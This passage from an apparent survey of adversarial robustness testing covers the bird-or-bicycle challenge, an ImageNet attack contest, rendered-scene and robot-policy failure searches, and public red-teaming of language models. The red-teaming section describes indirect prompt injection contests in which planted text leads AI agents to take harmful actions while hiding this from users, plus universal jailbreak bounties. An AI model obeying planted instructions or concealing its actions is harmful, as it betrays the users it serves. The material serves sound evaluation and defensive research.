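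Cen and colleagues check this automatically with something close to a formal rule. One program breaks the original claim into a subject, a relation, an object and qualifiers such as dates. A second program tests whether each part still follows from the rewrite, with explicit checks on dates and quantities. The result matched human experts' verdicts on 87.5% of 400 rewrites. However, the experts rejected about 19% of the rewrites that the program accepted, so even the corrected success rates may be somewhat too high.

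Other recent attacks do better. In *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), three annotators read 300 texts that language models had rewritten to evade detectors of AI-written text, and found at least 92% fluent and still on topic. Being fluent and on topic is a weaker requirement than keeping every claim intact, but it may be enough here because the correct answer depends on who wrote the text, not what it means.

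Some testers have replaced the human panel with models. *S1-Evo* (2026), which describes an attack that adds misleading context, used language models to check whether 400 attacked inputs kept their correct answers, and the models judged that about 97% did. Such checks need to be compared with human judgments. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a model judge with two annotators on 150 examples. The judge was less reliable at deciding whether an attack was valid than whether it had worked. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.64 to 0.68 on whether the attacked text kept its meaning, and 0.80 to 0.86 on whether the target model had invented something.

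### Leaving out ambiguous inputs

A test limited to inputs on which everyone agrees may miss the cases that do the most harm. Suppose a hospital tests a model only on the 90% of scans about which five doctors agree, and the model gets 99% of them right. If it would get only 70% of the other scans right, those scans will account for more than three-quarters of its errors in use. An attacker who knows about this gap can also exploit it, for example by trying to get a prohibited photograph past a filter when moderators would disagree about whether it breaks the rules.

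There are still good reasons to start with the clear cases. If a picture could fairly have either of two labels, an attacker can push the model from one to the other and claim a success, so Fazlija and colleagues require each original image to have exactly one correct label. A failure on a clear case, such as confidently labelling an obvious bird a bicycle, is also hard to dispute because the developer cannot attribute it to an ambiguous picture. Brown and colleagues note that building a model that never makes a confident mistake may be possible only when the task is unambiguous.

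These reasons justify a restricted test as a minimum standard, but they do not justify treating a pass as evidence about difficult inputs. The tester should at least report how many inputs the panel discarded and the model's outputs on them. High confidence on a picture that divides the panel is worth knowing about, even though nobody can mark the answer wrong.

Some ambiguous inputs have a correct answer that the panel cannot see. A later biopsy can show which doctors read a scan correctly, and the hospital can then add that scan to its test. In other cases, the tester can ask the panel how the system should act instead of how to label the input. Five people may disagree about whether a dark shape in the road is a child or a bin bag, but they may all agree that a car must not drive into it at full speed.

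## Running an open contest without input limits

The unanimous panel was part of a planned contest, which Brown and Olsson announced for a group of researchers at Google and OpenAI in *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (September 2018). Defenders would submit image classifiers, attackers would submit images without any perturbation budget, and both sides could win money. Defenders aimed to build a classifier that never makes a confident mistake.

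### The bird-or-bicycle task

For each picture, a classifier had to answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Brown and colleagues wanted a task that people could do reliably on any picture, and that ordinary classifiers already did perfectly when nobody was attacking them. The task also had to be too hard for a hand-written program. Otherwise the organisers would have had to decide what counts as machine learning, and they expected the best entries to fall near the boundary of whatever definition they chose.

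Attackers could photograph birds, render them with 3D software, paste pictures together or generate new ones. Brown and Olsson invited "absolutely any image of a bird or a bicycle", but the panel's instructions required the bird or bicycle to take up at least half of the picture, lie wholly inside the frame and have nothing in front of it. Photorealistic renderings counted, but toys and paintings did not. The panel would therefore have rejected a bicycle half hidden by a parked car, which a self-driving car has to recognise every day. The organisers had dropped the limit on distance from a starting image, but they had to limit content to get labels that nobody would dispute.

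A defence would go through these steps:

1. The defender submits a classifier with readable, open-source code. On a private set of clean photographs, it has to answer at least 80% and get all of those right. It must also withstand every adversarial image that attackers have submitted so far.
2. Every few weeks, a review board "stakes" the most promising defences, which means attaching a small prize for breaking them. A team can also put up the money for its own defence, and gets it back if nobody breaks the defence.
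3. Attackers receive everything: the code, the training code and the trained weights. Each team may submit up to ten images a day.
4. At the end of each week, the organisers publish the new images and show each one to the panel, which has at least three members. An image is valid only if they are unanimous. A defender who disagrees can appeal to the review board.
5. If the classifier confidently gives the wrong label to one valid image, the defence is broken.
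6. The first defence to survive for 90 days after staking wins half of the prize pool. Before paying, the board re-examines every image that the panel rejected.

The limit of ten images a day protects the panel from overwork but hardly slows the attackers, who can run the classifier on their own computers and submit only images that fool it. A slow classifier would hinder them more. The rules allowed a classifier to take up to a minute per image on a graphics processor, and at that speed one processor could test about 130,000 images in 90 days.

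Surviving for 90 days would have shown that nobody who tried had broken the defense, which is informative only if skilled people had reason to try. Brown and colleagues put off deciding the size of the prize pool.

### The warm-up and its scoreboard

Before opening the contest, the organisers wanted evidence from a warm-up that some defence could withstand three fixed attacks. The spatial attack tries a grid of shifts and rotations on each picture until one combination fools the classifier. SPSA changes each pixel by at most a small, fixed amount, and estimates the gradient from how the classifier's outputs respond. The boundary attack uses only the classifier's final decisions, and moves along the border between the two labels to look for a misclassified image close to the original. The warm-up used 1,000 images for each of the first two attacks and 100 for the third.

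| Entry | Clean images | Spatial | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on bird and bicycle pictures | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Zhang and Li, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Qin and Uesato, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scores are accuracy at 80% coverage, so a model could leave a fifth of the images unanswered. Google supplied the two ResNets as undefended baselines. The ResNet trained on ImageNet performed well against shifts and rotations but almost always failed against the pixel attacks.

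After Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the first perfect entry, the organisers wrote that they were verifying it with their advisory board and preparing to launch the full contest. The project's public page has no later news, and the code of Brown and colleagues was last changed on 17 September 2020. The page doesn't indicate that the full contest opened or explain what held it up.

### What a perfect warm-up score proves

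Brown and colleagues expected people to beat the fixed attacks with what they call uninteresting defences, and they built one in a few lines of code. It adds a little random noise to each picture, then rounds the classifier's outputs to exactly 0 or 1. The noise keeps moving the border that the boundary attack follows, and the rounding hides the small differences that SPSA uses to estimate a gradient. Both attacks fail, but the underlying classifier is no better. An attacker who read the code would change the attack. The defence does not stop the spatial attack, which tries every combination and does not rely on a stable border or small differences in the outputs.

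The name of Qin and Uesato's entry, LLR_ADV_TRAIN, suggests that it used adversarial training rather than a trick of this kind. Their score is good evidence that a classifier can resist these attacks on this task, which is what the warm-up was meant to test. It is much weaker evidence of how the same classifier would have done in the contest. A defence that failed on 1% of boundary-attack images would still have a 37% chance of passing all 100 in the warm-up, but a single failure would have broken it in the contest. The contest's attackers could also have studied the defence first and used kinds of pictures that none of the fixed attacks produces.

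### Winning by refusing to answer

Brown and colleagues explicitly allow a defence to use the simple strategy of answering only when a picture looks like the clean photographs and abstaining on everything else. A defence may abstain on every adversarial image, and its designers may use any method to decide when to abstain.

A defender could not carry out the strategy by memorising the clean test set, because the set is private. A team might gradually work out its contents by submitting many versions of a defence, so the organisers reserved the right to run extra tests. The defence would therefore have to recognise ordinary photographs in general, and the attackers could read the code that did this. They would need only one picture that the defence accepted as ordinary but labelled wrongly.

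Even the test set attack, which uses only unaltered photographs, might be enough to beat a defence. Suppose a defence answers 80% of ordinary bird photographs and gets one answer in 100,000 wrong. An attacker who runs a million new bird photographs through it should find about eight mistakes. Surviving such a search would be an achievement, even for a defence that abstained on every strange picture.

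The objection is stronger as a complaint about usefulness. A winning defence could refuse to classify one ordinary photograph in five, along with every bird in fog and every bicycle seen from above. Some applications can pass such cases to a person, but a car has to do something even when it cannot identify what is ahead. The rules also give attackers no credit for making a classifier abstain, although that might be all an attacker needs to shut down a service. The organisers could have reduced this problem by adding a second private set of unusual but non-adversarial photographs and requiring defences to classify a minimum share of those too.

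### The 2021 contest on ImageNet

A later contest, at the 2021 CVPR conference on computer vision, had attackers but no competing defenders. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) reports 3,007 submissions from around one hundred teams. The winning team's paper, *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), puts the number of teams at 1,559, presumably because it counts everyone who registered.

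The organisers picked 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models classified correctly. Teams had to alter them so that the models got them wrong, without having access to the models. In the first two stages, a program calculated the score:

score = 100 × attack success rate × naturalness × similarity to the original

Each of the three factors lies between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues included similarity to stop teams from submitting unrelated internet pictures that the models happened to get wrong. They call such entries meaningless for their purpose. In the bird-or-bicycle contest, the same pictures would have been valid attacks.

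In the final stage, the organisers ran each finalist's program on 5,000 photographs the teams had not seen. Five people compared every successful image with its original. If a majority thought the image no longer showed the same thing, it scored nothing. Otherwise it earned up to one point, depending on their average quality rating on a five-point scale.

The winner scored 2,210 out of a possible 5,000. The team in fourth place fooled the models with 95.5% of its images, compared with about 78% for the winner, but its successful images averaged only 1.9 out of 5 for quality, compared with the winner's 2.85. (Both averages count images that had lost their meaning as zero.)

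In practice, this scoring led teams to bring back the perturbation budget. The winning team looked for the smallest maximum-norm change that would fool its own test models, starting at 4/255 and going no higher than 64/255. The fourth-placed team tried many other methods before settling on maximum-norm changes because the scoring program gave them higher scores. The fifth-placed team also used a maximum-norm budget. No rule limited the size of a change, but every visible change lowered a team's score, so teams had little reason to look for the large, harmless-looking changes that a real attacker might use.

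### Public competitions for language models

Organisers of contests for language models can more easily allow any input, because they can forbid certain outputs instead. They call these contests red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its faults. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, opened a platform for them, the Arena, in September 2024. By late 2026, the company's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed 19 public competitions.

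Two open contests tested AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as email and web browsers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which ran for a month in spring 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later, smaller contest.

| | Agent Red Teaming Challenge | Indirect Prompt Injection Arena |
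|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize pool | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In each scenario, an agent used simulated tools to do a job, and participants tried to make it break a stated rule or take a harmful action. In the first contest, they could talk to the agent directly or plant text in material it would read. The second contest allowed only planted text, an attack called indirect prompt injection. In most of its scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no hint that anything had gone wrong.

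In the 2025 challenge, automated judges made the first decisions, and participants could appeal them to experts at government AI institutes. In the second contest, a program usually checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model judged the reply.

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest, and every model failed at least once. Under the bird-or-bicycle rule, one failure breaks a defence, so every model would have counted as broken and there would have been no way to rank them. The organisers instead reported attack success rates, which in the second contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios and Gemini in all 37.

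Such rates depend on the attackers as well as the models. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and gave each participant a differently ordered list to spread the effort across models. Between 130 and 160 people attacked most of the models, which makes the ranking more believable. The absolute rates are harder to interpret because a small number of skilled people strongly influenced the results, and participants could see more of the agent's situation than a real attacker normally would. For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

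*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan competition with $300,000 in prizes, which released new scenarios every week until 2 November 2026. Its sponsors include Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 clever participants could usually get past even the best-protected models within about a day, but that models have since become substantially more robust.

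Other exercises aim for a broad range of participants. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot linked to NIST, the US standards institute, in which 457 members of the public enrolled to test three language models. It also covers a Singaporean challenge on cultural bias that spanned nine countries and languages. Professional attackers from one country might well miss an insult recognisable only to speakers of another language.

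### Bounties for a single difficult find

AI companies also run bounties, which usually pay for one difficult result instead of many easier ones. A common target is a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on a whole list of forbidden questions. In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants tried to get a guarded version of Claude to answer ten such questions. An attack counted as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail.

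Nobody in that group managed it, despite a reward of up to $15,000. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed a worrying gap. He has a point, since someone who wants one dangerous answer doesn't need a method that works on all ten questions. Requiring success on every question suits a narrower concern about attackers who need reliable help through every stage of a long project.

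The number of questions also affects how hard the target is. If an attack has an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it has an 11% chance of clearing ten questions and a 33% chance of clearing five. OpenAI's *GPT-5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set ten questions and offered $25,000 for a single prompt that cleared them all, plus $10,000 for the first team to do it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same top prize for five questions, which probably made the target easier. Comparing only the prizes would miss this change. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

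### Choices for the organiser

The 2025 agent challenge paid partly for the number of successful attacks, and partly for speed and for being first to break a target. Paying for each success encourages people to reuse whatever works. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a larger number of attacks may be the same attack repeated. After removing exact copies, Dziemian and colleagues still found 63 nearly identical attacks from one participant, which worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. An organiser who wants variety could pay only for the first success against each model in each scenario, or pay less for an attack that closely resembles an earlier one.

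Organisers also have to decide how much of the test to reveal. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) examines a contest in which teams built AI agents for industrial work. Among 13 entries, scores on the public execution test had almost no relation to scores on the hidden one (a correlation of −0.13). Thirteen entries are too few to support a general rule, and nobody in that contest was attacking the agents, but the result is a reason to keep some scenarios hidden, as the CVPR organisers did with their last 5,000 photographs.

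Entry requirements affect who looks for attacks. Brown and colleagues would have accepted attacks from anyone with a published research paper, and asked everyone else to email the review board. The best performer on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, who might not have entered under those rules. Contests that test AI agents now demand more technical skill, and Fredrikson says that fewer people are both able and willing to take part. Gray Swan has responded with beginners' challenges and training certificates. It also requires a person to direct any AI agent that entrants use, and bars anyone who lets one run unattended.

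The organiser then has to decide what to publish. Brown and colleagues planned to release every image with each panel member's answer, so that anyone could check the verdicts. A misleading picture of a bird can do little harm, but an attack that extracts weapons advice could be dangerous. Participants in OpenAI's biology bounties therefore sign non-disclosure agreements, which leaves outsiders unable to check the results. As a compromise, Dziemian and colleagues gave each company the attacks on its own models and the British and American government institutes the full data. They published only 95 attacks, which had worked on one open model but on none of the closed ones.

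Brown and colleagues would not open the main contest until somebody had conclusively beaten the fixed attacks, and a perfect score took 15 months to appear. They could have run a small two-sided round in the meantime, even with weak defences. It would have tested the panel, the appeals and the weekly schedule, and shown what kinds of pictures people submit when anything is allowed.

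## Searching rendered scenes, object poses and simulated conditions

The contests relied on people to think up inputs and, for images, on a panel to label them. A computer can do much of this work if it draws the images itself. The tester describes a scene with a few numbers, such as an object's position, its rotation and the brightness of the light. A program called a renderer turns the numbers into an image, the model under test responds, and a search program adjusts the numbers to look for a failure. Nobody has to label the image, because the tester chose the object.

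Write w for the scene's numbers, R(w) for the rendered image and f_t for the probability that a classifier gives to some wrong label t. The search is then:

maximise f_t(R(w)) over w

The search has no perturbation budget, so it can turn a bus upside down and change nearly every pixel the bus covers. It still has few variables to search. Six numbers fix the pose of a rigid object, three for its position and three for its rotation, whereas a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. Trying ten settings of each of the six numbers takes a million renders. Having so few variables also limits the action space, since a search over pose and light will never produce a bus covered in snow.

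*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general tool for such tests. The user supplies 3D models of objects and surroundings, lists the changes a vision model should withstand, and chooses a rule for picking which scenes to render. The user can also combine changes to expose failures that testing one change at a time would miss. For instance, an ImageNet classifier generally recognized an orange at double zoom, but not against one sunlit mountain background. The researchers also rendered a coffee mug filled with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every mixture from only 20.7% of the viewpoints.

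A rendered image's automatic label is only as reliable as the 3D model it comes from. In *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) checked their 2,618 objects by reversing the search and looking for at least one view of each that a classifier got right. Three classifiers all missed the same five objects, mostly long ones such as a bullet train, until the researchers moved the camera closer. This confirms that every object is recognisable as its category from some angle, but people still have to check whether it is recognisable from the angle at which a model fails.

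### Strange poses of familiar objects

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested image classifiers on renders of familiar objects at odd angles. It used 30 detailed 3D models, mostly of things found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. The main target, a Google classifier called Inception-v3 that was trained on ImageNet, correctly labelled 83% of renders from ordinary angles. When a program placed the objects at random positions and rotations, the classifier's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

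The classifier's mistakes on the other 97% were not necessarily avoidable, because random placement includes objects so distant that they cover few pixels and objects so close that little of them fits in the frame. Alcorn and colleagues themselves say that assigning every possible pose to a category is an ill-posed task.

Their test of small changes largely avoids this problem. They started from poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, then changed one number at a time to find the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically about 8 degrees for tipping the object forwards or backwards, 9 degrees for rolling it sideways and 10 degrees for turning it left or right. Moving the object two pixels across the image could also be enough. These errors are much harder to excuse, because people who recognise a fire engine will normally still recognise it after a ten-degree turn.

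For each object, the researchers then took 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence and tested other models on them. AlexNet, an older classifier, missed 99.9% of them and ResNet-50 missed 99.4%. But AlexNet also missed 99.67% of random poses, so it would have missed nearly all of these however the researchers had chosen them. The result is more informative for YOLOv3, which locates objects in a scene and was trained on a different photo collection. On 13 objects it was trained to recognize, it missed 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified, compared with about 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly.

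Adding rendered poses of 30 objects to AlexNet's training data helped mainly with those same objects. Its error rate on random poses of them fell to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven new objects from the same categories fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. AlexNet had apparently learned how those 30 objects look from all sides, which is much less useful than learning how buses in general look when tipped over.

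These classifiers are now old, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came close to people's accuracy on the unusual poses that Ollikka and colleagues rendered. Viewpoint still affects ordinary image classifiers, though. Galella and colleagues tested 20 of them, from AlexNet to more recent designs, on 5,000 scenes per object. Newer classifiers were generally more accurate, but for all 20, the camera's distance and height were among the three factors that most affected the results. The researchers suspect that ImageNet has too few photographs from the distances and heights at which the classifiers fail.

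### Choosing a search method

Random sampling works well when failures are as common as they were for Inception-v3. It is less efficient when the tester wants one particular error, such as classifying a fire engine as a boat. Alcorn and colleagues compared three ways to find such targeted errors. Each search began from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps.

Continuing to sample at random produced the chosen wrong label in 78% of trials. The finite-difference method did so in 92%. It nudges one number, w_i, up and down by a tiny amount and compares the losses:

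slope for w_i ≈ [ L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2) ] / h

Here L is the loss for the target label and h is the size of the nudge. The program estimates the slope for every number, then moves the object in the direction that lowers the loss. Alcorn and colleagues described each pose with nine numbers, using two for each angle so that 359 degrees counts as close to 1 degree. Each number needs two renders, so each step takes 18. A step of random search takes only one, so some of the method's advantage over random search may have come from rendering far more images.

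A differentiable renderer can compute the full gradient in one calculation. An ordinary renderer gives no useful gradient because a pixel switches abruptly from one surface to another as an object moves, but a differentiable renderer smooths out these switches. In this experiment, the approach reached the target in only 32% of trials because its gradients were noisy, though its set-up was too different for a direct comparison with the other two figures.

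Differentiable rendering is more useful when there are thousands of values to adjust. *Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used it to design a surface pattern for a mustard bottle that would draw a robot gripper away from a can of soup. Finite differences would have needed two renders per value at every step. With gradients, 10,000 steps took about five hours on one consumer graphics card. The differentiable renderer rendered only the bottle, and an ordinary simulator rendered the rest. The attack required full access to the robot's neural network.

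Several recent tests use CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), which needs neither gradients nor access to the model's internals. It works in rounds:

1. Draw a batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution centred on the current best guess.
2. Render them, run the model and rank the scenes by how close the model came to failing.
3. Move the centre towards the highest-ranked scenes, and stretch the distribution in the directions where they lie.
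4. Repeat until the model fails or the budget runs out.

Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, found that gradient descent through a differentiable renderer worked poorly on their scenes, and they attributed this to the small number of parameters. CMA-ES worked with as few as three parameters. This fits the earlier example of the linear classifier, where a gradient attack succeeded by adding up thousands of tiny effects. With only a few parameters, there are few effects to add up, and the search has to get past many local optima, where every small change looks worse.

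| Method | Suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common failures, and as a baseline for other methods | Misses rare failures |
| Finite differences | A few parameters and a fast renderer | Two renders per parameter at every step |
| Differentiable rendering | Thousands of parameters, such as a surface pattern | Needs the model's gradients and a special renderer |
| CMA-ES | A modest number of parameters, or a model the tester can only query | Often takes hundreds of runs |

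### Failures in familiar conditions

Madan and colleagues controlled the training data to rule out the explanation that a network might miss, say, an upside-down bus simply because its training photos included hardly any. They rendered about half a million images of 11 kinds of object, drawing the camera and light settings evenly from fixed ranges, and trained several networks on them. They then used CMA-ES to search for failures close to a correctly classified image, without leaving those ranges.

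For ResNet18, a small image network, the search succeeded from 71% of the starting images and moved the camera by an average of only 1.83% of its range. When it changed only the lights, it succeeded in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.5%. Three vision transformers were easier to fool, and moving the camera made them fail on about 85% or 86% of images.

None of these networks was very accurate even on ordinary test images. ResNet18 got 75% of them right, and the others got between 58% and 82%. If a network gets a quarter of all scenes wrong, and those scenes are scattered everywhere, a search will find one close to where it starts. Nearby failures might be much rarer for a network that gets 99% of images right.

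Madan and colleagues have some evidence about accurate networks, but it comes from an artificial task without images. The networks learned to separate two groups of points, with each point described by between 20 and 500 numbers. They classified more than 99% of random test points correctly, so random testing alone would have made them look nearly perfect. But CMA-ES found an error near almost every starting point unless the training set was very large. With 100 numbers per point, adding 20,000 of these errors to 100,000 training points made no difference.

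### Searching for failures in robot control

In robotics, the model's output is a series of movements, and the tester wants to know whether they complete a task. Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Eva-VLA*, used CMA-ES to test vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce commands for a robot arm. The tasks came from LIBERO, a set of simulated jobs such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each search varied one of three things:

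- the rotation of an important object, described by three angles
- a light, described by its position, spread and brightness
- the position on the table of an ordinary picture, such as a QR code

The search tried to maximise this score:

score = −[ cos(a₁, b₁) + … + cos(a_N, b_N) ] + λ × F

Here a₁ to a_N are the robot's commands in the unchanged scene, and b₁ to b_N are its commands in the changed one. F is 1 if the task fails and 0 if it succeeds. The cosine of two commands is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions, so a scene scores higher the more it changes the direction of the robot's commands. This lets the search make progress before it finds a failure. But a robot can often pick up a cup in several ways, so a different movement may still succeed. Liu and colleagues therefore made λ, the bonus for a failed task, very large. In a task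 of 100 steps, the cosine part lies between −100 and 100, so any λ above 200 ranks every failure above every success.

Each search tried 10 scenes per round for 50 rounds, or 500 scenes in all. The table gives average failure rates across four groups of tasks.

| Model | Unchanged scenes | Random rotations | Rotations after search | Light after search | Picture after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
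| OpenVLA | 23.5% | 56% | 83% | 63% | 71% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 42% | 68% | 48% | 56% |
| UniVLA | 7.3% | 49.5% | 88% | 34.5% | 63.8% |
| π0.5 | 4% | 35% | 86% | 12% | 46% |

π0.5, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, was the most reliable of the four in unchanged scenes and coped well with lighting. Rotated objects defeated it almost as often as they defeated UniVLA.

The rise from 35% to 86% shows how much worse the worst rotations are than typical ones, but it doesn't show that CMA-ES was needed to find them. The 35% is the failure rate for random rotations. If each rotation independently had a 35% chance of causing a failure, a tester who tried five at random would find at least one failure 88% of the time. Random search would probably need more than five tries, because some tasks are harder to disrupt than others, but a fair comparison would allow it the same 500 tries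 as CMA-ES.

Liu and colleagues searched for a cluster of scenes in which the robot tends to fail, rather than isolated failures. When they spread the cluster of rotations ten times as widely, π0.5's failure rate on one group of tasks dropped from 98% to 18%.

### Whether the task is still possible

Liu and colleagues let objects take any orientation, to imitate accidents such as a knocked-over cup. This can change the correct answer. If a robot is told to put a ball into a basket that is upside down, it must first turn the basket over, which a simple gripper may be unable to do. The rotation doesn't affect the label "basket", but it can make the label that matters in robotics wrong, namely that the task should succeed.

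The 86% may therefore include impossible tasks. If 30% of the scenes were impossible, π0.5 would have failed in 80% of the others, and if 60% were impossible, it would have failed in 65% of the others. The model would still look fragile in either case, but comparisons between models or between kinds of change could shift substantially, since moving a light or a picture does not make a task physically impossible.

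Retraining provides some evidence that the task was possible in many of the scenes. After Liu and colleagues trained π0.5 on scenes the search had found, its failure rate under the worst rotations fell from 85.8% to 56.8%, while its failure rate in unchanged scenes rose only from 4% to 5%. The remaining failures may include both impossible tasks and mistakes that more training could correct, which can't be told apart from the failure rate alone.

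A tester could check whether the task in a failing scene is possible by giving the scene to a person with a remote control, or to a planning program that knows exactly where everything is. It would be easier to run several robot models on the same scene, because one success by any of them proves that the task is possible. If they all fail, the task may still be possible. Lee and colleagues used only starting positions from which the robot succeeded without the attack. That is enough for their mustard bottle, since repainting a bottle does not make a can of soup harder to reach, but it would not be enough for rotations, which can make a possible task impossible.

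Another approach is to choose changes that preserve the task. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) moved objects only in ways that kept the relation named in the instruction, such as a bowl being next to a cookie box. They also moved the camera and the arm's starting position. The changes were preset, with no search for the worst case, but the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, still fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started elsewhere. Moving the camera leaves the robot and the objects where they were, so the camera result is clearer evidence of fragility than the free rotations.

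Fei and colleagues also found that models can ignore their instructions, a weakness that no search over scenes would reveal. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT performed about as well with a blank instruction as with the original one. When the researchers asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robots still tended to go for the original object. A model that has memorised one movement for each scene can pass many tests in which the task never changes.

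Retraining OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs in varied scenes raised its success rate under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the robot arm's starting position changed. The same program generated the variations for training and testing, so the gains may be smaller for kinds of change that the program does not produce.

### Lights, traffic and other moving conditions

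Conditions can also change while a robot is working. In *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) adjusted the lighting in simulated homes where agents had to find objects or visit rooms. In its static version, the attack repeatedly tried a slightly brighter and a slightly darker room and kept whichever led the agent further astray. Brightness ranged from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.05, which gives only 31 levels, so a tester could try them all.

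On one task, an agent called SPOC failed in 23% of previously successful episodes under random lighting and in 60% under the worst lighting that the search found. A program that could also switch the light on and off at chosen moments raised the failure rate to 96% with unlimited switching and to 65% with at most three switches. Few homes have lights that flicker at the moments that would make the agent fail. When the light is fully off, it is again unclear whether the task is feasible, and the agent may be right to stop.

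Repeated attempts can also produce failures by chance. Li and colleagues describe agents that draw each action from a probability distribution, so the same agent could succeed on one run and fail on the next. If an agent failed 5% of the time regardless of lighting, 20 attempts would have a 64% chance of including at least one failure. A tester should rerun each failing scene several times and compare the results with the same number of reruns of the original scene.

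In a driving simulator, a search can vary the weather, the road layout and the behaviour of other road users, and a program can detect crashes automatically. The search can also easily find crashes that no driver could avoid. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 12 metres to stop, even if the brakes act instantly. A search that may place a pedestrian five metres in front of the car will succeed against any system that cannot steer around them. The tester should count a crash only if some available combination of braking and steering would have prevented it. World models, neural networks that generate the simulated surroundings, add the risk that a search will exploit errors in the simulator instead of in the driving system.

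### From the renderer to the real world

Even when a task is possible and the failure is repeatable, the renderer may have caused it. Alcorn and colleagues checked for this by comparing renders with photographs. In 56 pairs showing the same kind of object in the same pose, Inception-v3's top label matched 71% of the time. They also collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and reproduced the poses with their 3D models. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier got 98.3% of the renders wrong too, but this is weak evidence of agreement because it failed on about 97% of random poses anyway. Agreement was much poorer when the photograph looked ordinary, since the classifier got about 45% of those renders right. Videos of four real objects, including an umbrella and a street sign, give better evidence that unusual angles cause errors outside the renderer, because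 the researchers found frames in them that Inception-v3 misclassified.

In a more demanding check, Leclerc and colleagues made a 3D model of a real studio and chose ten rendered scenes for each of several objects, five that a classifier had got right and five that it had got wrong. They then rebuilt and photographed every scene in the studio, using a phone app to line up the real object with the render. The classifier's success or failure on the photograph matched its success or failure on the render 85% of the time. Guessing would have matched about half the time, since half the scenes were failures. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as a hammer and a drill, probably because reflections are hard to reproduce.

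The 85% may be too optimistic for scenes found by a thorough search. Leclerc and colleagues were mainly interested in how models perform on average. A search that runs for hundreds of rounds will favour any scene that fools the model, even if the error comes from an unrealistic shadow or reflection. A more thorough search may therefore find more of these unrealistic scenes.

Madan and colleagues tried to get closer to real images by starting from ImageNet photographs. They used a neural network to generate the view from a slightly different camera position, and CMA-ES again found small shifts that made classifiers fail, including CLIP, a model trained on images and text. Some of the generated views were blurry, and the researchers excluded them. They also say they cannot be sure that the remaining images resemble the classifiers' training photographs.

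A simulator for robots has to model friction and contact accurately, as well as appearance. Liu and colleagues repeated their three kinds of change with a real arm and two cameras, on three tasks of putting one object into another. Each kind of change caused failures, and the arm often moved jerkily, as it had in simulation. This confirms that such failures also happen outside the simulator, but three tasks are too few to show that they happen as often.

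A tester can treat simulated failures as unconfirmed and rebuild a random sample of them with real objects. The sample should also include scenes that the model handled correctly, as in the studio experiment. A simulation that leaves out glare, dust or worn surfaces can miss real failures as well as produce false ones, and a tester who rebuilds only the simulated failures won't find the ones it missed.

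## Searching with image transformations and generative models

A renderer needs a 3D model of every object it draws. A tester who has only photographs can rotate, shift or recolour them instead. The tester can also use a generative model, a neural network trained on example images to produce new ones.

### Turning, shifting and recolouring photographs

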